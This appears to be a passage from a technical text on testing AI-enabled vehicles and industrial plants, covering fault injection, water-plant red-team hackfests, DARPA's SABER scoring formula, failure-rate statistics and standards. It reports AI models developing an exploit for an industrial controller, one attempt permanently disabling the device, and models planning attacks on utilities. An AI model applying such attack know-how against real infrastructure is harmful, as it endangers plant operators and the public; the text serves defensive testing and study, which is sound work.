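In fault injection, testers deliberately cause a fault, such as a frozen reading, a late message or a flipped bit in memory, and record what the system does. Bulusu's classification can serve as a checklist. Its six layers, from the physical process to the network, and three kinds of effect (wrong values, wrong timing and a wrong model) give 18 combinations to try.

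Most random faults do no harm, because the next good reading corrects them. *ML-based Fault Injection for Autonomous Vehicles* (Jha, Banerjee and colleagues, 2019) tested driving software from Nvidia and Baidu in simulation. Several weeks of injecting random faults produced no safety-critical failure. The researchers then used a probabilistic model to predict which faults would be dangerous in which traffic situations, and found 561 safety-critical faults in under four hours. A low failure rate under random faults may therefore only mean that the testers have not yet injected a fault in a situation where it is dangerous.

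A useful test report gives the number of faults, the share that became system-level failures, and how long each failure took to develop, because a fallback has to act within that time. Fan and colleagues reported all three for their small wheeled robot, which left the track in 17 of 19 attacked runs, typically after 93 steps.

### Red-team exercises

In a red-team exercise, testers act as attackers under agreed limits on time, access and damage. *Assessing the Effectiveness of Attack Detection at a Hackfest* (Adepu and Mathur, 2018) describes two such exercises on the SWaT water-treatment testbed.

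| | 2016 | 2017 |
|---|---|---|
| Attack teams | 3 from industry, 3 from universities | 1 from industry, 4 from universities |
| Defence teams | 3 from industry, 3 from universities | 2 from industry, 2 from universities |
| Preparation on site | 12 hours, observing only | Two sessions of 4 hours, with trial attacks |
| Time to attack | 3 hours | 2 hours |

The organisers gave the attackers technical details of the plant a month in advance, along with published descriptions of the defences. Each team chose to act as an "insider", who could touch the sensors and pumps, or a "cyber-criminal", who could not and had a limited number of attempts. The targets included valves, pumps, pipe pressure, tank levels and chemical dosing, as well as the data shown to operators. Teams earned more points for attacks that needed fewer privileges or got past more detectors.

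Adepu and Mathur's detector used hand-written physical checks. One required the flow meter to show water moving whenever the valve was open. The checks ran inside the plant's controllers, which were among the attackers' targets. The plant also had a separate detector connected directly to the sensors, a sensible precaution against an intruder who reprograms a controller.

Adepu and Mathur also showed how an attack on data can have physical effects. They froze a tank's level reading while the tank was draining. The controller started a pump that soon ran dry. The flow fell to zero and the pump became noisy. A longer attack could have overheated and destroyed the pump, unless a mechanical cut-off had stopped it first.

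The detection results from such an event don't apply directly to a working plant. The attackers had documents that an outsider would lack, and in 2017 a laboratory engineer helped them prepare. But they had only a few hours, whereas a real intruder may have months. The defenders could only raise alarms, so the exercises did not test recovery. The first event led the researchers to improve the detector by adding several new checks.

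The exercise has since grown. iTrust (2023), the university centre that runs the testbed, reports that 41 teams entered the 2023 edition and 11 reached the finals, where they attacked linked water, power and gas testbeds over the internet. A separate Singaporean exercise in 2022 tested defenders, with more than 50 people from 17 organisations spending two days detecting and responding to live attacks.

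### SABER

Most published attacks on learned components take place in simulators or laboratories. DARPA, the US military's research agency, started the SABER programme to try such attacks on military vehicles in the field. According to DARPA's *SABER* page, nobody has demonstrated them in practice "in operational settings", so the risks remain largely unknown. In the test of commercial cars' sign recognition, 2 of 30 combinations worked, which suggests that results can differ greatly outside the laboratory.

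*Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (Bastian, 2025) describes a plan for a red team to attack a self-driving ground vehicle for nine months, then a drone for another nine. The team may combine physical objects, adversarial inputs, computer intrusion and radio interference. It tries to lower the ground vehicle's average speed or make the drone's mission fail, so SABER measures system-level effects from the start. In SIGNAL Media's *DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming*, Bastian, who manages the programme, said that earlier work had been "overly focused on the model" and had neglected sensors, data links and the surroundings.

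The programme scores the red team's effectiveness R as

R = 1/(θ₁P + θ₂T + θ₃C)

Here P is the vehicle's performance under attack divided by its performance without one, T and C are the scaled time and cost of preparing the attack, and the weights θ add up to 1. Suppose the weights are equal, the attack halves the vehicle's speed, T is 0.4 and C is 0.6. Then R is 2. The programme's goal for the last experiment in each series is a 40 per cent increase over the baseline, which in this case means 2.8. The team could reach that by cutting T and C by 43 per cent each, without slowing the vehicle any further. A rising score may therefore mean that attacks have become quicker and cheaper to prepare, which is still bad for the vehicle's owner, even if they do no more harm.

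The red-team exercises in DARPA's SABER programme will compare attackers with different levels of access to the system, from full knowledge to almost none, according to *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025). That comparison would fill a gap, since many published attacks assume full knowledge. But participants need DARPA's approval to publish, and the programme does not cover developing defences.

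SABER is still at an early stage. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *BAE Systems to help defend military artificial intelligence (AI)* (2026) reports a $3.9 million contract awarded in February 2026. Kitware (2026), a software company, announced a two-year, $4 million contract in May. The plan allows four months of preparation, so the ground-vehicle exercises should be under way by now if preparation began in February. No results appear to be public.

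### AI models as the attackers

In September 2026, the security company Forescout published a test in which an AI model attacked an industrial controller. Its researchers had a working attack on one controller and wanted to adapt it to a similar one from the same maker. They gave Anthropic's Claude the attack, a copy of the second controller's software and the device itself.

The model needed a lot of help from the researchers. Claude Sonnet 4.6 first found a different flaw from the intended one, and a later session produced an attack that did not work. It then crashed the controller but could not run chosen code on it. The researchers switched to Claude Opus 4.6, directed it to the relevant part of the software, supplied analysis and corrected false leads. The final stage took 8 hours and 32 minutes of model time, spread over several days, and cost $535.74. Once the model had solved the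 main problem, it produced two working demonstrations in 12 minutes, both of which only sent network messages.

The researchers then asked for a program that would give them lasting remote control. One of Claude's attempts wrote to the wrong part of the memory and permanently disabled the controller. Forescout concedes that the same researcher might have done the original job faster and more cheaply without AI, and without losing the device.

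This was one attack on one device, and it stopped at the controller. Nobody tried to manipulate a pump or hide the effects from an anomaly detector. The models were also weaker than the best available at the time, so an attacker with a current model would probably need less human help.

Another set of tests covered only planning. Sabin (2026), in *AI is getting better at hacking power and water systems*, reports that the security company Frenos gave ten models information about industrial targets and asked them to work out the steps of an attack. Three models succeeded in roughly 90 per cent of attempts, while three others that Frenos also considered frontier models succeeded in 18 to 32 per cent. Frenos did not name the models, which makes the results hard to check. A sound plan can still fail on a real device, and Forescout's session shows how much work it may take to carry one out.

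### What a run without failures proves

Suppose a system fails with probability p in each trial and the trials are independent. The chance of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 per cent upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5 per cent:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is −2.996. After 300 trials without a failure, the failure rate could still be as high as 1 per cent. The approximation is too pessimistic for very small samples, but the exact limits are still high. Fan and colleagues' robot stayed on the track in all five runs with random changes to its readings, which is compatible with a failure rate of up to 45 per cent.

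The same rule applies to hours of operation. To show with 95 per cent confidence that a system fails less than once per million hours, testers need about three million hours without a failure. A hundred cars driving day and night would take nearly three and a half years to reach that total. If one failure occurs, the requirement rises to about 4.7 million hours.

Even then, the bound is an average over the conditions in the test. If fog accounts for a thousandth of the three million hours, the cars have driven 3,000 hours in fog without a failure, and the bound for fog alone is one failure per thousand hours. The hours also may not be independent, because the cars run the same software.

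The bound doesn't apply to an attacker, who can choose the conditions. If a pattern of sensor errors that always causes a crash arises by chance once in ten million hours, three million hours of testing would miss it 74 per cent of the time. Testers can't apply the rule to red teams either. If 20 teams fail to break a system, testers can't conclude that the next attacker has at most a 15 per cent chance of success, because the teams are not a random sample of attackers. A later attacker can also learn from the teams' failures, and can repeat one successful attack against every copy of the system.

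A software update weakens the evidence because the hours belong to the old version. Suppose engineers are 99 per cent sure that an update has left the failure rate at one per million hours, but see a 1 per cent chance that it has introduced a fault that causes one failure per thousand hours. The expected rate is then

0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 1,000 ≈ 11 failures per million hours

The small doubt about the update now matters more than all the earlier driving. This is a particular problem for learned components because retraining can change every parameter in a network and alter its behaviour in situations the developers did not mean to affect. A reviewer of hand-written code can at least see which lines have changed. Repeating the old tests helps find only the failures they cover.

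### What standards ask for

Because no practical amount of driving can settle the question, standards for learned components ask for an argument supported by several kinds of evidence.

ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, covers AI in road vehicles. It is a "publicly available specification", which ISO can issue faster than a full standard. Developers who follow it set safety requirements for the learned component, show that the training and test data suit those requirements, test the component both alone and within the larger system, and keep monitoring it in service.

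UL 4600, whose third edition dates from 2023, covers autonomous products such as driverless cars. It requires a safety case, a structured argument that the product is acceptably safe, with evidence for each claim. The company has to consider a long list of hazards, get an independent assessment and update the argument when experience on the road contradicts it. UL 4600 sets no pass mark and no minimum number of miles. Companies can therefore use evidence from simulation, test tracks and service, but the result depends heavily on how sceptical the assessor is.

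In December 2025, the US agency CISA, its Australian counterpart and partner agencies published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*. They advise operators of industrial plants to test AI systems away from the live plant first, keep people responsible for safety decisions and make sure the plant can fall back safely if the AI fails. The guidance is not legally binding and gives no number of trials or acceptable failure rate.

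### Turning incidents into tests

Real incidents give testers conditions they did not think of. In August 2026, attackers hit water and wastewater utilities in 12 US states, changed passwords and left some operators temporarily unable to monitor their systems. Cybersecurity Dive reports that some utilities briefly suspended water service and others had sewage floods. Another plant could turn this into an exercise by blanking its operators' screens without warning and measuring how long they take to regain control by hand. It could also remove a controller in the middle of a shift, because even a failed attack can destroy one, as happened with Forescout's controller.

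After a driverless car fails, engineers can rebuild the scene in a simulator and vary the cones, the light and the traffic. They should run the old software first. If it doesn't fail in the rebuilt scene, the scene lacks whatever caused the failure, and a pass by the new software is little evidence that the fault is fixed.

Which incidents testers can use depends on the reporting rules. Since 2021, NHTSA has required companies to report certain crashes involving automated driving, but this does not cover a car that drives between cones without hitting anything. Waymo reported its cars' autumn entries into closed lanes in a recall filing instead. Other companies' near misses may never become public, although they would make equally good tests.

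Incident databases also mix different kinds of events. The OECD's AI incident monitor lists Forescout's laboratory accident under the title *AI-Assisted Exploit Development Destroys Industrial Hardware in PLC Security Test* (2026). The entry is useful for finding test cases, but anyone counting attacks on industry would have to leave it out.
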